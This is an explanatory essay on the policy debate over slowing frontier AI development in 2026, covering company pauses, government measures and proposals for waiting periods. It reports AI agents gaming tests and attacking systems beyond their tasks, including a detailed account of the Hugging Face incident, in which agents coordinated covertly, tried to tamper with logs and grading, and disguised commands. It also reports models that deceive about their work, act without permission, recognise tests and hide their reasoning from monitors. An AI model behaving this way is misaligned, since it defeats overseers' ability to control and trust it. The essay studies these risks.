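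Qian thinks much of the anxiety comes from advantages that matter little for frontier models. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks enough advanced chips to use the extra power for AI. Of 100 leading Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. She may underestimate how much a government has to worry about being wrong. The seven-month lead is an estimate, and officials who lost it by relying on a bad estimate might not be able to regain it. Her argument still exposes a gap, because nobody who makes the case for getting ahead first has said when to stop.

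### What companies have done

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department early in 2026 showed how little one company's refusal can achieve. Anthropic refused some of the department's demands on safety grounds, and the department responded by using Claude less and labelling the company a supply chain risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that, hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics say its agreement leaves broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens.

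In July 2026, 1,386 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement saying that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

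The statement calls for the ability to slow down without calling for an actual slowdown, and it commits no company to anything, which probably explains why so many senior people could sign it. Ilya Sutskever, who once led OpenAI's Superalignment team and now runs his own AI company, commented that pacing works only if it is international and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

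Companies' safety rules also take rivals' actions into account. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The clause therefore doesn't allow OpenAI simply to copy the least careful competitor, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the change, says the whole framework is not much of a commitment.

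Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it withdrew that promise in February 2026 and defended the change by discussing what would happen if a single developer paused. This is the same reasoning as in the racing model, and it makes a promise to wait regardless of what rivals do hard to keep once they are close.

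OpenAI nevertheless slowed down later that year without an agreement. In July, its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. In early August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that a different model, Astra, might have reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the level at which a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. The company said that the new security work had been very costly and had caused long delays, and that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

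The largest run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the threshold and said that its safeguards were good enough for release. In the company's tests, which were modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never tried to break into surrounding systems, whereas its predecessor tried 56% of the time. This result is weaker evidence than it appears, because outside testers found that Astra could often recognise a test.

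OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and later decided not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal account that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. thezvi suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by holding back its own most powerful models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or somebody else caught up. Such conditional restraint is easier to keep than a promise to wait alone, because a company can end it if a rival does not cooperate.

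These pauses are evidence against a strict reading of the racing model, in which OpenAI would have had no reason to stop. One explanation is that a company pays for some of the harm its models do. In a post quoted in The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, David Sacks told companies that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" and needed nobody's permission to slow down. Another is that a deceptive model is a worse product, and Altman described the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra as a normal one. Neither reason would make a company wait for years, or wait because of a danger its customers cannot see. The pauses OpenAI has described in detail lasted weeks.

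In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI wrote that its September pause came at "a real competitive cost" and that it had made such decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. It proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It also published its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a step towards a shared scale. In the racing model, sharing information like this makes the race more dangerous, because rivals learn how close they are. Sharing it would help if it led to common standards that companies could check, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027.

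### The reports of November 2026

On 24 November, Axios reported, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the employees worried mainly that reinforcement learning can teach models to win rewards by getting around the rules, and that the most advanced systems increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees thought the companies could fix these problems, while others wanted training to stop.

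OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold back even when doing so would hurt the company. The report relies on anonymous sources, so outsiders can't tell how many employees hold each view. But the companies did not dispute in their replies that the problems exist, and OpenAI had already withdrawn one model for similar reasons.

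A second Axios report, on 25 November, described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will and should safely hand some authority to superintelligent AI. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any such transfer, as Altman had earlier in the month. Amodei denied wanting people to surrender their free will and called the suggestion absurd. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* also quotes him as saying that "we may want limits" on recursive self-improvement.

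The dispute affects the race by changing the enmity between companies. A company can accept losing if it trusts its rival to use superintelligence well, but if it thinks the rival would give away human control, it has a reason to finish first even at some risk. Public arguments about each other's intentions could strengthen that reason.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments often say they will act when the evidence of danger is good enough. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review first published in January 2025 and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" in deciding when to act. Measures taken early on thin evidence may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but if governments wait for strong evidence, the danger may arrive before they are ready, and some measures may no longer be possible.

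Whether to act now or wait for more research depends partly on how soon the danger could strike. Suppose early action costs 1 unit and prevents a disaster that would cost 20, and there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. Acting now costs 1, while never acting costs 2 on average, so acting now is better than never acting. But if a year of research would reveal whether the danger is real, waiting for the result is better as long as a real danger has less than about a 47% chance of striking during that year. That chance is higher with a faster-moving technology, which weakens the case for waiting.

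In the example, waiting produces better evidence, but for AI it may not. If models keep getting better at recognising tests, a government that waits a year could end up with more capable models and less reliable tests.

OpenAI strengthened its research security after the Hugging Face break-in, when another company had already been harmed. With Astra, it slowed down on preliminary evidence, which further tests confirmed within a month. OpenAI risked fairly little by acting early because it could reverse the decision. A treaty or a law would take longer to agree and longer to repeal, so a government has more reason to want good evidence first, but also more reason to start preparing before it has any. *Pacing the Frontier* asks for tools for slowing down, which suit this situation because they would be useful if the danger proved real and would do little harm if it did not.

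### What governments have done

President Trump has given the clearest refusal to slow down. On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. The next day, Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep that lead, because "whoever wins with AI wins." Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation, without giving details, and blamed the warnings on "negative forces" raising things that would not happen. He later called the companies' concerns a hoax. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, also wanted some guardrails without losing the country's edge.

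Trump and David Sacks raised a reasonable suspicion about motives, since companies that already lead an industry can benefit from rules that newer competitors struggle to meet. But Trump's own argument is incomplete. A country benefits from winning only if the winner's AI works as intended, and in the racing model the chance of that depends on how careful the winner was, not on who the winner is. Trump also said winning would help deal with the risks, but he did not explain how.

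Sixteen days after his remarks in Ireland, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading AI companies. In December, Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and none of these steps requires anyone to slow down.

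The administration has used stronger powers on individual models. In June, an executive order created what it called a voluntary framework for giving the government access to new models before release. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for 19 days, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes a description of the arrangement as, in practice, an involuntary licensing system. So a government that rejects a general slowdown can still stop a particular release when it sees a security threat.

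Chinese officials have also warned about AI's risks to security and governance, as The Korea Times reports, but they have not slowed their companies. ChinaTalk expects Beijing to face a harder decision when a Chinese company builds a model that can damage computer systems as much as Anthropic's Mythos can. A co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai predicted in June that this would happen before the end of 2026. Beijing could then license such models, restrict them or let companies release them freely.

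In October, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The controls would exempt technology that companies have already made public. Because they apply to exports, they would not limit how quickly Chinese companies develop new models at home.

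Britain is seeking an international agreement on AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Agreement on disclosure and checks could help with the problem OpenAI described, because companies and countries would know more about how careful their rivals are. The compact is still a proposal with no agreed text, and much of its value would depend on whether the United States and China joined.

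In the United States, the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Some of them responded quickly to the first Axios report. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants the employees to speak publicly and has co-sponsored a bill to ban superintelligence. Senator Brian Schatz said it was "absolutely indefensible" to wait until next year to act. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI laws have become much more likely. But a new law would normally need Trump's signature. Congress can hold hearings and demand documents without him, which may at least produce better evidence.

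Public opinion favours more caution. 80,000 Hours reports that two-thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. MundoNow's *Trump Rejects Slowing AI Development Despite Growing Warnings* (2026) cites an NBC News poll in which 70% were more concerned than excited about AI. Neither figure measures how many people would accept a slowdown if they expected China to continue, or how much they care about AI compared with other issues. The same Transformer analysis found that AI did not seem to decide votes in November outside some local races and ballot measures.

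### Which commitments bind

A commitment restrains a company in a race only if the company would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Most of the promises described here don't meet this condition, because the company that made the promise can also change it. The table compares these promises with the main legal rules.

| Commitment or rule | What it requires | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
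| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing; it asks the US government to support new tools | Nobody |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Sufficient safeguards at stated levels of capability | OpenAI, which can revise it |
| White House accord | Safety teams and outside auditors | Nobody in law, because it is voluntary |
| Manchester Compact | Nothing yet | Nobody yet |
| US export controls | Withdrawal of a model, if the government orders it | The Commerce Department |
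| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Publishing a safety framework and following it | California's attorney general |
| EU AI Act | Managing serious risks from the most capable models | The European Commission |

The California law makes some voluntary promises partly binding. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, but can change it if it publishes the new version with a justification. OpenAI (2026) explains in a separate document how its practices fit this law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Next Web reported in August that the European Commission could now restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

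These laws can penalize a company for poor safeguards or a missing report, and they give companies some assurance that their rivals face the same requirements. None of them requires developers to wait until researchers have solved a foundational problem. The closest thing to a compulsory stop so far, the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, applied to two of the company's models and did not prevent anyone else from training a better one.

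## Choosing when to slow down

Because no law makes developers wait, people who want more time for safety research have to persuade companies or governments to grant it. They could ask for a slowdown now, or for one later, when models will be more dangerous but also more useful to study. Others think any slowdown would do more harm than good.

The best date to slow down depends partly on how the extra time will be used. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) names three abilities people need to develop advanced AI safely: building each new level of capability safely, tracking how much risk it brings, and holding development back when safety requires it. Powerful models help researchers with the first, but much of the work on the third, such as protecting models from theft, can start before such models exist.

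### The six-month pause proposed in 2023

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed it, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Labs and outside experts were supposed to use the pause to write shared safety rules, but no leading company stopped training.

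Critics asked what safety researchers would do for six months. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a post from the debate that followed, describes alignment as a feedback loop in which researchers notice bad behaviour, correct it and check whether the correction worked. A pause would have left them testing ideas on models no more powerful than GPT-4, which developers could already align fairly well. Amodei makes a similar point with his comparison to studying human psychology through bacteria.

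Some people who were very worried about AI had a different objection, which was that calls for a pause might produce only a partial one. *We're not ready* argued this even though it held that the world was far from prepared for even early versions of catastrophically dangerous models. Researchers could move to countries that had not paused, and governments might ban large training runs while companies kept improving their methods and buying chips.

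The first objection is convincing about alignment experiments but less so about security. *We're not ready* also warned that AI companies' information security was inadequate and would take a long time to fix. Engineers needed neither a better model than GPT-4 nor a pause to begin that work. Six months would not have been enough to finish it, but three years later poor security is one of the main reasons people give for slowing down.

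### Amodei's case for slowing down in 2026

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei writes that he still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, but that two developments have since convinced him AI companies must slow down. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors. He fears that, unchecked, this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

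The second is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The attack did little economic damage, but Amodei worries about a more capable group of agents that is no better aligned. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months, such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He would use the extra time to study and align current models, strengthen their safeguards and have outside evaluators confirm the results. The public would also have longer to debate how society should use AI. Training would continue at a slower pace.

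His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The slowdown would come from the other two, which depend on other people. METR's November estimate suggests that Anthropic has sped up in the meantime.

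Amodei assumes that lessons from today's models will apply to later ones when he claims that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Irving's doubts about models that surpass their supervisors are a reason to be cautious about that assumption. Amodei's claim would look wrong if researchers spent a year on alignment methods that worked on current models but failed on the next generation.

### The Hugging Face incident

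The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that would prove it had succeeded. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible.

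OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but they all installed software from the same internal repository. Agents with impossible tasks noticed traces of the others there and began leaving messages in the names of folders. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer without breaking into anything. They assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not built such a check, and the agents could have cheated successfully at that point. Instead, they spent days trying to replace the target software, alter the logs or interfere with the grading. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the group.

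By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents were attacking Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Agents joined in even though they noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. The activity died down on 12 July after many of the agents' runs ended.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and more than 1,000 very long transcripts. They analysed these largely with AI agents, which were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised the command it was running, though only on a small scale. The researchers also missed a small part of the agents' communication, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

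The incident supports Amodei's view that researchers can now study behaviour that the models of 2023 were too weak to show. It is weaker evidence that such agents would seek power for its own sake, since these were trying to get a passing score. Christiano thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an AI takeover attempt would, but that the agents did not aim for a complete takeover or treat humans as obstacles. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers expect similar incidents as agents become more capable, even with stronger controls.

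### Christiano's case for slowing down now

Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures, three public talks he gave in Toronto in November 2026, by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that people who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks the chance would be about 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real figure is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to go quite that fast.

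In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within 12 months at about one in three if there is no slowdown. He said the risk of a takeover in that time looks more like 10% than 1%, and would be significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. For example, if half of the cases with superintelligence ended in a takeover, the risk would be about 17%.

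Christiano says he has no quantitative model behind such numbers and no set of similar past events to compare with. He relies partly on mathematics, where he thinks AI brought more advances in October than in the previous decade, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He thinks machine learning could see a similar surge, though it is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power. He sees no evidence that progress will slow by itself in the next four years.

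Christiano's main reason for slowing down now is that companies may be unable to do it later. He told Patel that if a company built a very powerful model, found it dangerous and delayed using it, there is a good chance that somebody would steal or leak the model or the techniques behind it. The company would then have a rival with the same technology, which would make further delay too risky. He also doubts that companies and governments are good enough at assessing risk to notice in time that something is going wrong.

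He therefore wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The time would go towards security, risk assessment and governance, so that people could stop development when it mattered most. This argument doesn't depend on today's models being very dangerous, or on researchers being close to solving alignment.

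The AI itself might also resist later action. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a warning that an AI system could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI was the problem or the government was abusing its power. By then, they might also depend on the system and fear falling behind anyone who kept using theirs.

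It is hard to decide how much security Christiano's proposal should require. thezvi (2026) says in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, a commentary on the interview, that it seems impossible to protect a model from a hostile state once it runs on cloud computers around the world. A model that a company keeps internal is easier to protect. If companies had to be able to withstand attacks by any state before they resumed, the pause could last indefinitely. Slowing now would look like a mistake if the weights were no harder to steal after a year.

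### The case for slowing down later

Someone can accept most of these fears and still prefer to wait before pausing. One reason is Bostrom's model, in which safety research goes fastest just after AGI becomes available. Another is that development might speed up after a pause. One commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* argued that progress could partly catch up with its earlier trend, so powerful AI would arrive later but people would have less time in the critical period just before it.

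Suppose dangerous AI is three years of normal progress away, and companies pause for two years. Chips and ideas build up during the pause, so progress then runs at twice its normal speed until it catches up with the original trend.

| Start of the two-year pause | Dangerous AI arrives after | Delay gained | Time taken by the last year's worth of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 3 years | None | 12 months |
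| Now | 3.5 years | 6 months | 6 months |
| After 2.5 years | 4.75 years | 21 months | 33 months, including the pause |

The later pause produces more than three times as much delay and gives researchers two years with nearly dangerous models. But if dangerous AI is only two and a quarter years away, companies that plan to stop after two and a half years will stop too late. If there is no catching up, both pauses produce the full two years of delay, so the early one loses its main disadvantage.

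People who want to wait before slowing down also need a signal to stop waiting. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes the point at which AI agents become highly capable of doing research and engineering by themselves. It calls this a natural deadline for having safety, security and governance measures ready, because dangers could grow quickly afterwards. That point may already have arrived, since METR thought Anthropic's July models might have passed an early-warning threshold of this kind.

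In Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the AI security company Gladstone AI, predict that the American and Chinese presidents will negotiate a slowdown only after an AI incident kills people. Jeremie Harris gives the example of a month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and kills two million. He says the technology to verify with confidence that China has stopped does not exist yet, so the United States should develop it in the meantime.

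They may be right about politics, but a plan that depends on a disaster works only if people survive it with enough control to respond. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it a major warning shot and thought it might be the last.

*Pacing the Frontier* calls for preparing the tools for a slowdown. This preparation is compatible with either date, but anyone who chooses to wait is relying on it to be finished in time.

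Some invented numbers can illustrate the choice. Suppose a year's slowdown would reduce the risk of a takeover by 3 percentage points now, or by 9 points later because researchers would learn more from the models. If a later slowdown has only a 30% chance of happening, planning on it reduces the risk by an expected 2.7 points, slightly less than slowing now. If people will accept only one slowdown, waiting is better if that chance is above a third. In Christiano's version, a year of work on security now also makes the later slowdown more likely. If it doubled the chance to 60%, the two together would reduce the risk by an expected 8.4 points.

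### The case against slowing down

The strongest argument for continuing at full speed is that, although AI is dangerous, a slowdown would leave the danger in place or increase it, and would cause other serious harms.

AI has advanced suddenly before, when unused resources had built up into an "overhang". Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* compares the current AI boom to the sudden spread of the web in the 1990s, when millions of people already had computers and modems. The chip industry was similarly large and ready before ChatGPT came out in 2022. A pause in training could create another overhang, and the jump that followed might be harder to control than steady progress.

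During a pause, companies would probably use their chips to run existing models for more customers, but they could move many of those chips back to training when the pause ended. A pause that covers algorithms, as Christiano proposes, leaves less of an overhang in methods than one that covers only large training runs, but it does not stop chips from accumulating.

AI development could be hard to restart after a long pause. Investors fund AI companies because they expect growth. If growth stopped for several years, investors might leave, research teams might break up, and a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone choosing that. Nuclear power is a discouraging precedent. Orders for new American reactors collapsed in the 1970s, and when the industry tried to build again decades later, it struggled to do so on time and on budget.

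One better precedent began in 1974, when leading biologists called for a stop to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety guidelines. Research resumed, and a large biotechnology industry followed. The pause was short and narrow, and its supporters also wanted the research to continue. A pause on frontier AI would be harder to keep short and narrow.

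Lost investment also reduces overhang, because if investors leave, companies buy fewer chips and have less with which to jump ahead. A short pause is more likely to end in a jump, and a long one in a failed restart. A critic who raises both objections should therefore say which kind of pause each one is about.

**Lost benefits.** Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If those cures prevented a tenth of the world's 62 million annual deaths, each year of delay would mean about 6 million more deaths.

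80,000 Hours replies that people could keep using today's models during a slowdown, and that businesses and scientists have barely begun to exploit them. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* agrees that current capabilities could produce years of innovation and growth, given more data centres. This is plausible for economic growth but less certain for medicine, where some cures may need better models. Even if the delay did lead to 6 million deaths a year, that is less than 0.1% of the world's population. Counting only lives, a year's delay would be expected to save more people than it lost if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.08 percentage points.

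**A slowdown gives power to whoever enforces it.** An authority that can stop AI training worldwide has to inspect data centres, decide who qualifies for an exception and punish those who disobey. It could use the same powers to protect its own AI projects or to spy on people. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi favours slowing down but accepts that this means giving some group of people a way to steer part of the world's future, and that there are reasons to worry about it.

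The philosopher Landemore (2026) proposes in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that a citizens' assembly decide the pace of AI development. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. This could make the decision more legitimate, but someone with the power to inspect and punish would still have to enforce it. Continuing at full speed has a similar problem, because the first company or government to control superintelligence could have far more power than any inspector.

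A slowdown could also restrain only the people who are already careful. Katja Grace, a researcher who founded AI Impacts, discusses this objection and whether AI is really an arms race in Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*. The objection is strong against public appeals, which a reckless developer can ignore, but weaker against a law that applies to every company in a country. Between countries, its strength depends on how large the American lead is and how quickly a slowdown would use it up.

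### Signs that a choice was wrong

| Choice | What people would do with the time | What would show it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slow now | Secure the models, set up outside evaluation and study the models that exist | Weights are as easy to steal a year later, or progress after the slowdown soon makes up the lost time |
| Slow later | Build tools for checking an agreement first, then study nearly dangerous models | Companies pass the agreed threshold without stopping, or discover too late that they have passed it |
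| Do not slow | Work on safety at whatever speed the next models allow | Incidents become more harmful faster than safeguards improve |

If slowing early turns out to be a mistake, people could usually still change course, though a collapse in investment would be hard to reverse. If slowing later or not slowing turns out to be a mistake, the evidence could arrive too late to act on. This favours slowing early when the two errors seem about equally likely, but an early slowdown could still be too long to justify.

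### Disputes that evidence could settle

Several of these disagreements are factual and could be tested. To test Christiano's claim that security is too weak for a later pause, companies could hire skilled attackers to try to steal a model's weights. Researchers could also choose an alignment method in advance, apply it unchanged to the next generation of models and publish the result. If such methods kept working, the year or two that Amodei describes would be more useful.

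OpenAI's pauses in August and September offer some evidence that training can restart after a short stop, since its largest run resumed within weeks. OpenAI could also use the perplexity measure it has begun to publish to show whether progress after the pauses was faster than its earlier trend. But a few weeks at one company would reveal little about a two-year pause across the industry, during which far more chips would accumulate and investors would have more time to leave.

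Waiting alone will settle the dispute over timelines only slowly. Suppose someone gives equal weight to Christiano's one in three chance of superintelligence within a year and a sceptic's 5%. If a year passes with no slowdown and no superintelligence, their confidence in Christiano's estimate should fall only from 50% to about 41%, because Christiano also thought superintelligence was unlikely to arrive that year.

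It is harder to test whether an incident like the Hugging Face attack could grow beyond people's ability to recover. thezvi thinks many people doubt that it could, and that this question is central to the disagreement. Agents that gained control of their own scoring might stop there, or people might notice the problem while they could still fix it. Researchers can study smaller versions in closed networks, but the July agents were supposed to be in isolated environments too.

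## Ways to slow development and the time each buys

A government that wanted to slow AI development would have to decide what to limit: the chips companies use for research, the models they use to do research, the training of new models or their release to the public. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" would involve. Opponents therefore attack measures that supporters don't want, and supporters promise benefits that might never appear.

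The choice of what to delay matters because delaying one part of AI development can leave the rest almost unaffected. For example, a six-week delay to a training run may postpone dangerous AI by only two or three days.

### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's own delays

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a possible US law. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and give evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) describes another requirement, that companies meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

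The law would also set what Amodei calls a speed limit. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei points out that AI companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as making chips' calculations more efficient. He wants a principled line somewhere between such jobs and a model building its successor without any human involvement or understanding. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

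Anthropic will begin with a much shorter wait of 14 days, which it may extend. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, it has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Anthropic has also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei said the pretraining delay had freed staff to work on security, and that they had found and fixed more than 18,000 issues.

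Tech Trenches' commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot check any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company alone will decide when its security is good enough to begin. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides which research counts. The commentary accepts that the delay is probably real, because Anthropic disclosed it to investors in October and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

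### How a waiting period slows research

Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout this period of rapid progress, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four.

These figures come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, in which better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI. A waiting period weakens this loop by making companies do research with older AI.

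A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. A company builds four models in turn, each of which would take a year to develop without AI's help. The company starts with a model that makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the first three new models make it three, four and six times as fast. The table shows how much different waiting periods delay each new model.

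| New model | Finished without a wait | Delay with a 14-day wait | Delay with a 75-day wait | Delay with a nine-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 6 | None | None | None |
| Second | Month 10 | 5 days | 25 days | 2 months |
| Third | Month 13 | 8 days | 44 days | 4 months |
| Fourth | Month 15 | 13 days | 69 days | 6 months |

With a 75-day wait, the company spends the first 75 days of work on its second model at double speed instead of triple speed. It gets a third less done in that time and finishes 25 days late. If the wait ends before the next model is ready, each new model adds a delay of

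waiting period × (1 − old research speed / new research speed).

These delays add up, so a waiting period postpones later milestones more than earlier ones. The formula also shows that a wait has little effect if each model is only slightly better at research than the last. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) observed that people who doubt AI will soon improve itself rapidly would lose little by accepting a waiting period, since it would hardly slow anything if they are right.

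Under that proposal, the wait would be about nine months. A wait that long would slow research and postpone the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals. The public would probably get each model before the company used it for research, which would give society more time to respond. The company would lose some research speed but could earn money from the new model during the wait.

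The main way around the rule is to argue about what counts as a new model. Developers keep improving a model after its main training run, and one reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal thought it would be hard to decide when training had ended. A company could also make many small improvements, each too minor to count as "significantly greater" capability. Lifland's estimates assume that the wait applies to every incremental improvement and begins in January 2027. He calls this generous, and real rules would probably delay development less.

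### Delaying a training run or a release

Lifland thinks a six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than a 14-day wait would. In the AI Futures Project's model, the pretraining delay postpones them by a median of two to three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher.

The delay is so short because research continues. Staff can use the six weeks to find better training methods, and the company can run other experiments on the chips that would have gone to pretraining. The later run then starts with better methods and recovers most of the lost time. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a restriction leads to faster progress afterwards only if it ends suddenly and progress can catch up with its earlier path. A short delay to one training run nearly meets both conditions.

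Anthropic's delay may still be worthwhile if its engineers use the six weeks to make the next model's weights harder to steal, because a rival would then be less likely to obtain a dangerous model. Lifland's figure leaves out this benefit because it measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive.

Delaying public release can give outsiders time to test a model and repair software that it could attack, but it does not directly slow research inside the company. For this reason, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count it as pacing. The company also loses customers and part of its lead. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said that Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back from February to June. Anthropic could still use the model in its own research during that time.

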